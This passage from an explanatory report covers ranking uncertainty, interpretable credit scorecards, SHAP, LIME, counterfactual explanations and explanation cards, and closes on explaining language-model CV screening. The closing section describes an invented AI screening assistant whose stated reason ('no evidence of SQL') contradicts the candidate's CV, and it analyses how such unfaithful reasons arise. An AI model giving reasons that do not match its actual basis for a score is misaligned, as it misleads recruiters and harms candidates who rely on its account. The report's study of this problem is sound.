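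*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a test for the order of any two ranked items, based on a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. The data establish the order if the whole interval is above or below zero, but not if it includes zero. Suppose the candidate ranked tenth scores 71, the eleventh scores 70, and the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 6. The two are statistically tied, so the recruiter has no good reason to invite only one of them based on their scores.

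The resulting uncertainty can be large. For the PISA mathematics tests of schoolchildren, the software paper *csranks* (2024) calculates with about 95% confidence that the United Kingdom's true rank is between 7 and 23, whereas Mexico and Chile each have only two possible places. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) describes how to collect every complete ranking that is consistent with the pairs whose order is settled. A recruitment tool could present this uncertainty as bands, such as "places 7 to 14, order not established".

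PISA scores come from samples of pupils, so it is clear what their intervals measure. A CV score doesn't come from a sample, so the provider has to say what it varied to get an interval. It might, for example, have run the language model several times or trained the scorer on different sets of past applicants. Such an interval shows whether the ranking is repeatable, but a repeatable ranking may still favour the wrong people.

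### Scorecards and rule lists

Unlike the models considered so far, a scorecard can be read in full. Each fact is worth a number of points, and the total corresponds to a risk. Lenders have long used scorecards. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression, the usual basis for scorecards, became the lending industry's default by the 1990s and still is in regulated consumer lending.

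An algorithm can choose which facts a scorecard uses and how many points each is worth. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a scorecard for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, being 18 to 24 at release adds another, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, has 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The algorithm searches for whole-number points that fit the data well, and a penalty for each fact used keeps the scorecard short.

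A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the answer. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors.

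The first rule also shows that a readable model can be objectionable, since it visibly treats young men differently from young women. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another rule-based method, cautions that such rules may reflect bias or measurement quirks and that users should not treat them as causal.

### Additive models and the missing 20 points

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) states it as g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ), where each s is the curve for one input and g is a "link function" that sets the scale on which the model adds the results. Because no input affects another's contribution, a person can inspect the curves one at a time.

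A scorecard that adds up separate effects can be wrong when those effects interact. Suppose the lender builds a scorecard from the single effects in its table. It starts at 5%, adds 5 points for high debt and adds 10 for a missed payment. This matches the original model for three of the four kinds of applicant. The officer's applicant has both problems, so the scorecard gives 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%, but the model gives 40%. Because the lender's threshold is 25%, the scorecard approves an applicant the model refuses.

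The result also depends on the scale on which effects are added. Logistic regression adds them on the log-odds scale, which is the same as multiplying the odds (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). High debt multiplies the odds by 2.11 and a missed payment by 3.35. Together they raise the starting odds of 1 to 19 to about 0.37, a risk of 27%. Although each factor has the same effect on its own in both readable scorecards, one leads to approval of the loan and the other to a narrow refusal.

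The repair is to add one line for the combination:

| Scorecard line | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 5 |
| High debt | +5 |
| Missed payment | +10 |
| High debt and missed payment together | +20 |
| Total | 40 |

This matches the original model in all four rows. The extra 20 points have their own line, so nobody has to divide them between debt and the missed payment. If the officer discovers that the late instalment belonged to another customer, she can cross out the last two additions and get 10% without running any software.

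Researchers at Microsoft developed the best-known model of this type, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM learns the curves from data and can include terms for pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that its explanations of individual predictions are exact, because each prediction is the sum of the terms. For a model without pair terms, the popular Shapley values are those same terms, each minus its average.

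An exact explanation can still be hard to read. There are 190 possible pairs of 20 inputs and 44,850 pairs of 300, so the software has to select a few. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that EBMs often learn pair terms so jagged that a practitioner cannot compare them with what experts know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a smooth, simple shape. On six datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted pair terms.

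### Rudin's argument

Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Her main point is that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If a simple model used as the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even a simple model that always agrees may rely on different facts. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, an explanation that uses race could match the outputs of a model that doesn't, and people could wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

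She adds that people need to combine a score with information the model leaves out. COMPAS scores do not reflect how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. She also says that long questionnaires make mistakes likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

The argument about faithfulness works against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but it is less convincing against answers to narrower questions. For example, "Without the missed payment, this applicant's score would be 10%" can be exactly true of any black box, even though it leaves most of the model unexplained. The firm can confirm it by running the model again without the missed payment.

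Rudin's other central claim is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and one she co-developed won a prize. When she worked on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results let her team correct the data and improve the predictions considerably.

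She explains why this might be common using the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that are about as accurate as the best one. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model, though she acknowledges that this is a conjecture. A large set would also mean that Freiesleben and colleagues' point about conflicting models applies to readable models too.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

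### How much accuracy is at stake

Credit-scoring researchers have often found that black-box models perform best. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Alonso and Carbo in which XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, consistently outperformed the other models tested.

The best recent evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets. *TabArena* tuned each model thoroughly before comparing them. One dataset covers credit card defaults and measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. *TabAbax* (2026) has a newer table of 99 entries for the whole benchmark. The table uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss.

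| Model | Readable | AUC on credit-card defaults, 2025 | Elo on all 51 datasets, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 0.745 | 988 |
| EBM | Largely | 0.784 | 1,254 |
| CatBoost (combined decision trees) | No | 0.785 | 1,400 |
| TabM (neural network) | No | 0.788 | 1,422 |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained model) | No | Not included | 1,957 |

On credit-card defaults, the EBM nearly matches the black-box models. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it puts about four fewer in the right order than TabM does. Plain regression, the simplest readable model, puts 43 fewer in the right order, so it is clearly less accurate here. The EBM entry averages several tuned models, which makes it harder to read, but a tuned EBM without that averaging still ordered about 783 of 1,000 pairs correctly.

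Across all 51 datasets, the black boxes clearly perform better. The Elo ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98 datasets in 100. These ratings ignore the size of each win, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's. The EBM's improvability averaged 14% in 2025, and *TabAbax* reports 21% after stronger rivals arrived. On the credit-card data in 2025, it was only about 2%. The EBM falls furthest behind where several inputs interact in complicated ways. When predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, its error was 80% higher than the best black box's.

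The benchmark may favor black-box models somewhat, because it splits each dataset at random and so tests models on cases much like those they learned from. A lender tests its model on next year's applicants, who may differ more from the applicants in the training data.

Choosing among interpretable models also requires testing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, EBMs had only a slight advantage, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best.

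Rudin's general claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. For credit scoring it still looks close to right, as long as the readable model can include curves and a few combinations of variables. Her weaker proposal is therefore more sensible. Under it, a provider that wants to sell lenders a black box should show how much better it performs than a good additive model on the kind of data those lenders have. The provider should compare calibration as well as AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but it would lower the score of the officer's applicant to 20%, and the applicant would get the loan.

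## Feature attributions and counterfactuals

A provider that keeps a black-box model can still compute an explanation for each output afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. In lending, a feature attribution gives each fact about the applicant a number for its share in the score, relative to a reference case. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant whom the lender would have approved. Most of these methods run the model many times on altered inputs and summarise the results, without examining the model's internals.

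### SHAP

The best-known attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

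The software starts from the reference case and switches its facts to the applicant's one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. The order matters, so it goes through every order and takes the average. If the invented lender's software compares the officer's applicant with someone who has neither problem, there are two orders:

| Order | Points for high debt | Points for missed payment |
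|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 5 (from 5% to 10%) | 30 (from 10% to 40%) |
| Missed payment first | 25 (from 15% to 40%) | 10 (from 5% to 15%) |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The two averages add up to 35 points, the difference between 5% and 40%. Shapley's rule splits the extra 20 points for the combination equally between the two facts.

For any number of inputs d, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

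Here φᵢ is the number for input i, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half, so debt gets ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 15) = 15.

Lundberg and Lee's case for this rule is a uniqueness proof. They ask for three properties:

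- The numbers add up to the score (local accuracy).
- An input that is missing from the case gets nothing (missingness).
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall (consistency).

Among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley's rule has all three properties, which is a good reason to prefer it to an arbitrary split. But the proof takes the value function v as given, so somebody has to decide what score the model "would have" without an input.

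### The choice of reference

Suppose the software uses the same model but compares the same applicant with someone who has high debt and no missed payment. Both have high debt, so switching that fact changes nothing and debt gets 0 points. The missed payment gets the full 30-point difference between 10% and 40%.

| Reference | Its risk | Points for high debt | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
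| Neither problem | 5% | 15 | 20 |
| High debt only | 10% | 0 | 30 |
| Missed payment only | 15% | 25 | 0 |
| Average over the 1,000 test borrowers | 12% | 11 | 17 |

Every row is correct, because each compares the applicant with a different reference. It is reasonable to ask why this applicant is riskier than someone with a clean record, or why they are riskier than other people with high debt. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of personal data rarely offer a neutral reference, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result. A provider could therefore make debt look harmless by comparing the applicant with other people who have high debt.

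The bottom row is closest to what the usual software does. It compares the applicant with each past borrower in a "background" sample and averages the results. For debt, the average is (400 × 15 + 300 × 0 + 200 × 25 + 100 × 0) / 1,000 = 11. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the background is part of what SHAP measures, so changing the background changes the quantity being measured.

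Sampling can also make explanations inconsistent. An exact calculation for a model with d inputs needs 2^(d−1) sets per input, or 524,288 when d is 20, so for larger models the software uses a sample. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one refused loan application, with the same model and 100 background cases each time. One run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. A loan officer who saw only one list would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

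When inputs are related, there is also a choice about how to calculate v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected score given only the facts in S. To make the calculation feasible, they suggest treating the inputs as independent, which means filling in the unknown facts from other borrowers at random. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

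Suppose the lender sends a reminder letter to everyone who misses a payment and to nobody else, and the file records the letter, but the model ignores it. If the software fills in unknown facts at random, the letter gets 0 points. If it fills them in based on what the known facts imply, the letter and the missed payment get about 7.5 points each, because the letter implies the missed payment. The officer would then see a fact that the model never used. Filling in facts at random avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of facts that cannot occur, such as a reminder letter without a missed payment.

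Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The loan officer's chart would need at least a line under it that names the reference.

### The usual misreading

Paying off the debt would move the applicant from a 40% risk to the 15% row, a drop of 25 points, and the applicant would get the loan. But "High debt: 15 points" looks like it means that the risk would drop by only 15 points. An officer who reads it that way calculates a risk of 25% and wrongly tells the applicant that paying off the debt would not help, because the lender refuses anyone at 25% or more.

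The 15 points for debt are an average of two steps. Only one starts from this applicant's situation, while the other measures the effect of debt for someone who has never missed a payment. The error is worse if the reference is an applicant with high debt only, because debt then gets 0 points even though paying it off would reverse the decision.

The officer's reading would be right for some models. A second lender's model might put the risk at 5% with neither problem, 20% with high debt only, 25% with a missed payment only and 40% with both. This model is additive, and its SHAP values for the same applicant, measured against a clean record, are again 15 and 20. Paying off the debt would leave the risk at 25%, and this lender would still refuse. Two lenders could therefore show identical charts to identical applicants, and the obvious advice would work for only one of them.

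### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case. Their method fits a simple formula to that neighbourhood:

1. The software breaks the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the facts in a file.
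2. It makes many altered copies, 5,000 in one of the authors' timings, and removes a random selection of parts from each.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy z a weight of exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original case x, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as copies become less similar.
5. It picks a few parts and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's scores from their presence or absence. The coefficients are the explanation.

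The lender's applicant has only two facts to remove, so there are four possible versions. Suppose a version's weight is divided by four for each fact removed. The best-fitting formula then starts at −7.8% and adds 21 percentage points for high debt and 26 for a missed payment. It gives this applicant 39.2% instead of 40%. It gives someone with neither problem an impossible −7.8%, but that version differs most from the applicant, so it hardly counts in the fit.

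LIME's answer depends largely on the width σ. If all four versions get equal weight, debt gets 15 and the missed payment 20, the same as SHAP. If versions with both facts removed get almost no weight, the numbers approach 25 and 30, which are the true effects of removing each fact from this applicant. A narrow LIME explanation therefore comes closer to what the officer wants to know, but she can't tell from the numbers how narrow it was. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as heuristic and derive the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values.

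Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not fit if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A provider could do this with little extra work, and an officer who saw a poor fit would at least know to ignore the chart.

Feature attributions work well for spotting irrelevant features that a model relies on. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a model that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Readers did not need the exact coefficients to see that these words had nothing to do with religion and that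 the high accuracy would not last on messages from elsewhere.

### Heat maps for images

Software can show an image's attribution as a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence. LIME estimates influence by greying out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, and fades it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late stage of a neural network to colour broad regions instead of single pixels.

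Integrated Gradients has the same problem with references as the lender's chart. A pixel that is black in both the reference and the real image has not changed, so its attribution is exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. A black reference could therefore mislead a doctor who checks whether a network used a black spot on the skin.

A heat map also shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not what the network responded to in them. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the network responded to the mole's colour, its edge or a ruler beside it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no patch can explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

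### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a refused applicant which values led to the refusal, and which other values would have led to approval if everything else had stayed the same, instead of dividing the decision into shares for each feature. Ideally the change is as small as possible. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

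Finding such a case is a search. For an applicant x and a target score y′, the software looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the new score moves away from the target, and the second grows with the distance from the real applicant. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. It also runs the search from several random starting points, because the search can get stuck on a poor answer.

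The lender's table is small enough to search by eye. The applicant's risk would be 15% without the high debt, or 10% without the missed payment. Both are below the 25% cutoff, so either change would flip the decision. The applicant can act only on the debt, because the missed payment is in the past.

The lender can confirm such a statement by running the model again on the altered case. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, consider this the main advantage of counterfactuals over methods such as LIME, which only approximate the model. The officer also cannot make the same misreading, because the altered case has its own score.

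### What counts as a small change

Which change counts as smallest depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade.

When changes were measured by the plain sum of squared differences, and race was restricted to its two recorded values, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, and another an average of −1.6. This measure gives a one-point change in grade average the same weight as a one-point change in exam score, although the students' averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7 and their exam scores from 18 to 48.

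The distance measure therefore divides each difference by the input's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median in the data) and adds up the results without squaring them. Adding them unsquared favours answers that change few inputs. With this measure, every student's grade average stayed the same, and the answers became short, such as an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

For the two black students, however, the answer included being white. Wachter and colleagues had picked a dataset on which models are known to disadvantage black students, and their counterfactuals showed this bias. But they warn that a counterfactual without race does not show that race played no part, because the same model produced the answers for the three white students, which did not mention race.

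Dividing each change by the feature's typical deviation accounts for how much people differ on that feature, but not for how hard it is to change. Suppose a model would approve an applicant if they earned €8,000 more or owed €4,000 less. If the typical deviation is €10,000 for income and €2,000 for debt, the distances are 0.8 and 2, so the software recommends the pay rise, even though most people would find it easier to pay back the €4,000.

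The formula also fails on the invented lender's data. More than half of its borrowers have no high debt and more than half have no missed payment, so the median deviation is zero for both facts and the formula would divide by zero. Mothilal and colleagues use a simpler rule for categories, which counts any change as 1 and no change as 0. They admit that this rule also ignores how hard a change is to make, since getting a degree is hard however common degrees are. Under their rule, changing the debt and changing the missed payment count as equally distant, so the search does not favor the useful change.

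### Changes a person cannot make

The usual remedy is to restrict the search. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) sorts inputs into those a person can change, such as a bank balance; those nobody can change, such as race; and those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. *ElliCE* (2026) adds limits on direction, so the software never suggests less education or more debt. With the method of Mothilal and colleagues, applicants could also set their own limits, such as an amount their income will not exceed.

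Limits on single inputs do not prevent impossible combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age. Mothilal and colleagues filter these out with causal rules that a person has to write. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, therefore also includes a requirement that the altered case be realistic, meaning close to the training data and consistent with how the inputs relate to each other.

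Filtering past events out of counterfactuals removes information that some applicants need. An applicant whose file wrongly includes another customer's late instalment needs to know that the late payment counted against them. Software that treats payment history as unchangeable would mention only the applicant's debt. Wachter and colleagues list checking the data for errors among the important uses of counterfactuals. A lender that wants to help applicants both find errors and get a better decision in future should run the search twice, once over what the applicant could change and once over everything on file.

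### Several valid answers

One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods for single cases give sufficient ones. In the lender example, paying off the debt is sufficient for approval but not necessary, because correcting the missed payment would also lead to approval.

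DiCE, software by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once. It favors sets of counterfactuals that flip the decision, stay close to the applicant's actual situation and differ from one another. It scores the difference between two counterfactuals at distance δ as 1 − 1/(1 + δ)², which is 0 if they are identical. For an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, "no high debt" and "no missed payment" differ in both facts and score 0.75, while "no high debt" and "neither problem" differ in only one and score 0.56. DiCE would therefore favor the first pair, which gives the applicant two separate routes instead of one route and a longer version of it.

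Someone still has to decide how many explanations to show and which ones. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that this choice gives the decision maker unchecked power. For example, a lender could truthfully mention only a missed payment, leaving the applicant with nothing to act on.

The same paper lists conditions that such advice depends on. One is that the model stays the same. If the lender retrains it while the applicant is paying off the debt, the promised approval may not come. Another is that further improvement never hurts an applicant's chances, so that someone who pays back more than the suggested amount does at least as well. Complex models do not always behave that way. Following the advice may also have effects outside the loan, so working longer hours to raise income could still be a bad idea.

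### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that these problems have a more fundamental cause than inadequate software. The paper was first titled *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, and a version from November 2026 has a new title and a new definition of "informative".

The definition starts from what the officer already knows, which might be only that the model belongs to some family, such as decision trees. When she sees one applicant's score, she can rule out every tree that would have given a different score. When she sees the explanation, she can also rule out every tree that would have produced a different one. F_predict is the set of trees left after she sees the score, and F_explain is the set left after she sees the explanation.

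Now take a random sample S of other applicants. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that the trees in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of scores on S than those in F_predict:

Pr(F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S) > 0, for large enough samples

An explanation is uninformative if it rules out none of the patterns that were possible before. The officer then learns nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

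Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation. In the table below, an anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant, together with the share of covered cases that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
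| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per input | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score changes at a limited rate and the user also sees the counterfactual's score |
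| Counterfactual that is provably the closest | None of the families they examine | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP shows why depth matters. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one input value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each sampled applicant in its own tiny region that contains none of those cases. It can then give the sampled applicants any scores without changing the explanation. The negative results still hold after any finite number of explanations, except for anchors that overlap.

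A provably closest counterfactual is an exception to this because it covers a whole region, showing that every case closer than the nearest approved one is refused. Ordinary software stops at a case that is close enough, so its users don't get this guarantee. Like the exception for anchors that always hold, this exception makes the paper's first title too broad.

The theorems cover tables of data and assume exact calculations, so sampling would add further error. They also assume that every input varies continuously and that no combination of values is impossible. Real credit files contain many yes-or-no facts, which the proofs do not cover. With the invented lender's two facts, SHAP does rule out some possibilities, because values of 15 and 20 against a clean record imply that the risk with high debt only is 5 points lower than the risk with a missed payment only. That describes other applicants,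 but it does not settle whether paying off the debt would get this one the loan, as the two lenders with identical charts showed.

Being informative is therefore a minimal requirement, which the paper calls necessary but not sufficient. The positive result for trees is also weak in practice, because the proof for a tree of depth K uses samples of about 2^K cases, which is over a billion at a depth of 30.

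The negative results are also strict in that they concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. A model that a lender trained on real data is unlikely to behave as erratically as the trees in the proofs. Günther and colleagues leave an analysis based on high probability to future research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. But the theorems show that an applicant or officer who relies on an explanation alone is also relying on the model being well behaved. Nothing in the explanation confirms that it is, though the provider can check because it has the model.

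### Explanation cards for loan applicants

Günther and colleagues (2026) propose explanation cards, which add the results of such checks to the explanation and set out in plain language which conclusions follow and which do not.

They begin with a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in it. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she reaches $14,000 at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher balance or income never hurts, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also think that people in a similar position would get the same advice. All of these beliefs could be false even if the counterfactual is correct.

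To address her assumptions, the card reports a region of stability, which gives a range for each input. The lender approves everyone whose values all fall within these ranges. A second region, around the applicant's present situation, covers people whom the lender refuses now but would approve after the same change. The paper proves that a counterfactual with either region is informative and that one with neither is not, even if going further in the suggested direction never hurts.

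Their example card uses German credit data with amounts in Deutschmarks. The applicant reads that:

- the system refused the loan because they have no savings, and they should open a savings account and save 100 DM;
- the advice holds as long as their savings stay above 100 DM and they do not open a checking account, whatever happens to their housing or other credits;
- changes in other facts, such as their job or the number of people who depend on them, may alter the decision;
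- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is the most useful line. Few applicants would guess that opening one could lose them the loan, and a supervisor who read it might ask why the model works that way. The card also shows how wide the region is, which matters because a region that allowed savings of only 100 to 101 DM would satisfy the theorem but be useless to the applicant.

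The paper computes these regions for a single decision tree, which is easy because each endpoint of the tree corresponds to a set of ranges, and the software only has to find the set that contains the counterfactual. The paper does not show how to do this for a large combination of trees or a neural network, the models for which a lender would most need a card. A region of stability also does not protect the applicant if the lender replaces the model before they reapply.

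### Explanation cards for doctors

The SHAP card is meant for the doctor in the earlier example, who could misread the values for age in a prediction of heart disease. It gives the prediction and then describes a local region made up of the 50 most similar patients in the data. On the example card, these patients are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. The card also gives their ranges for cholesterol, maximum heart rate and other measurements.

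A chart for each input follows. In the chart for age, a dot for each patient in the region shows their age and its SHAP value. If patients of the same age have very different values, the doctor can see that one patient's value is a poor guide to another's. A line through the dots shows the general trend.

Two dotted lines form an envelope around the trend. To draw them, the software takes each patient, changes only the age, and runs the model again at every age in the region. It then shifts each patient's curve to pass through that patient's dot. The dotted lines are the highest and lowest of these curves. If they are close together, the doctor can read the trend as roughly what would happen to the prediction at a different age. If they are far apart, the chart does not show how age affects the prediction.

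The envelope would distinguish between the two lenders with identical charts. At the first lender, the SHAP value for high debt, measured against a clean record, is 5 for people who have never missed a payment and 15 for those who have. Running the model again shows that debt adds 5 points for the first group and 25 for the second. The envelope at "high debt" therefore stretches from 5 to 25, a sign that the officer should not read the 15 as the effect of the debt. At the second lender, debt adds 15 points for everybody, so the curves coincide, the envelope has no width, and the officer could read the 15 as the effect of the debt.

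In the authors' tests, a model that combines 100 shallow trees produced a narrow envelope for one patient, while a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit produced a very wide one for another. In the second case, the user can't learn anything from the card about the input's effect, but the authors consider this a proper result because the user learns that the chart is unsafe to interpret.

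The envelope covers only the patients in the sample, not everyone who might fall within the region. Changing age alone can create unlikely patients, such as a 62-year-old with the maximum heart rate of a 29-year-old.

Under the accompanying theorem, SHAP values count as informative if they are stable enough within the region, but this guarantee can be weak. For a predicted risk of 40%, the tolerances for all inputs may together reach almost 60 percentage points, so a card could meet the condition and guarantee only that similar patients' risks stay below 100%. The doctor therefore has to check the width of the envelope as well as whether the values count as informative.

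Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on doctors or loan applicants. They leave user studies of how people interpret explanations and whether cards reduce mistakes to future work. The loan card is a few sentences long, and an applicant could probably follow it. The heart-disease card has a chart with dots, a trend line and an envelope for every input. Günther and colleagues find its content technical and hope somebody will develop a simpler one.

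## Explaining what a language model wrote

The explanation methods for credit scores assume that the input is a short list of facts and the output is a single number. Some recruitment software instead uses a language model, which reads a CV as running text and can return a score, a place in a ranking and a few sentences of reasons.

Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment software whose provider uses another company's language model at several stages, from extracting the text of each CV to scoring applicants. A recruiter makes the final decision.

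Suppose a recruiter uses an AI assistant to screen CVs for a backend software engineering job. The job requires backend experience, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and automated testing. These requirements come from one of the jobs that *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used to test four language models as CV screeners. The assistant gives an invented candidate 62 out of 100 and writes: "Three years of backend work and good testing experience, but no evidence of SQL." Her CV says she designed PostgreSQL tables and wrote the queries for monthly reports. PostgreSQL is a database queried in SQL, so the stated reason is wrong.

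### Why text is harder to explain

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The CV, the job description and the provider's instructions might come to 2,000 tokens. If each token counts as an input, an exact SHAP calculation for one token must cover 2^1,999 sets of the other tokens, a number with 602 digits. The provider can treat each line of the CV as one input instead, but even 20 lines are too many for an exact calculation on every candidate. Deleting single words also leaves broken sentences, and the model's response to those may be a poor guide to how it processes a normal CV.

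Another problem is that the provider has to choose which part of the output to explain. MiniMax-M3, one of the models tested by Roy and colleagues, gave the backend engineer's CV an average score of 72.0. Removing three of the required qualifications lowered the score to 59.5, but when the researchers asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

A scorecard returns only points, whereas a language model can also write reasons, and these can be fluent whether or not they match what determined the score. The sentence about SQL could have come about in several ways:

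- The parser lost the line about PostgreSQL. The sentence then accurately describes the text that the model received, and the recruiter would spot the fault if the screen showed the extracted text beside the original CV.
- The score came from a measure of how similar the CV is to the job description, and a language model wrote the reasons afterwards. The sentence is then no account of how the score arose.
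- The model received the line and still wrote that there was no evidence of SQL. The line may or may not have counted towards the 62.

Each measure for sorting out such cases needs a different kind of access. The recruiter usually sees only what the provider shows on screen, and the provider depends on what the language model's developer makes available.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can show |
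|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A developer that releases them, or an open model | How likely the model was to write these words |
| Stated confidence | Ordinary use of the model | What the model writes when asked how sure it is |
| Source citations | The CV | Whether a passage supports a claim |
| Written reasoning | A developer that releases it | The text that the model wrote before its answer |
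| Explanation after the answer | Ordinary use | A possible reason, which someone has to check |
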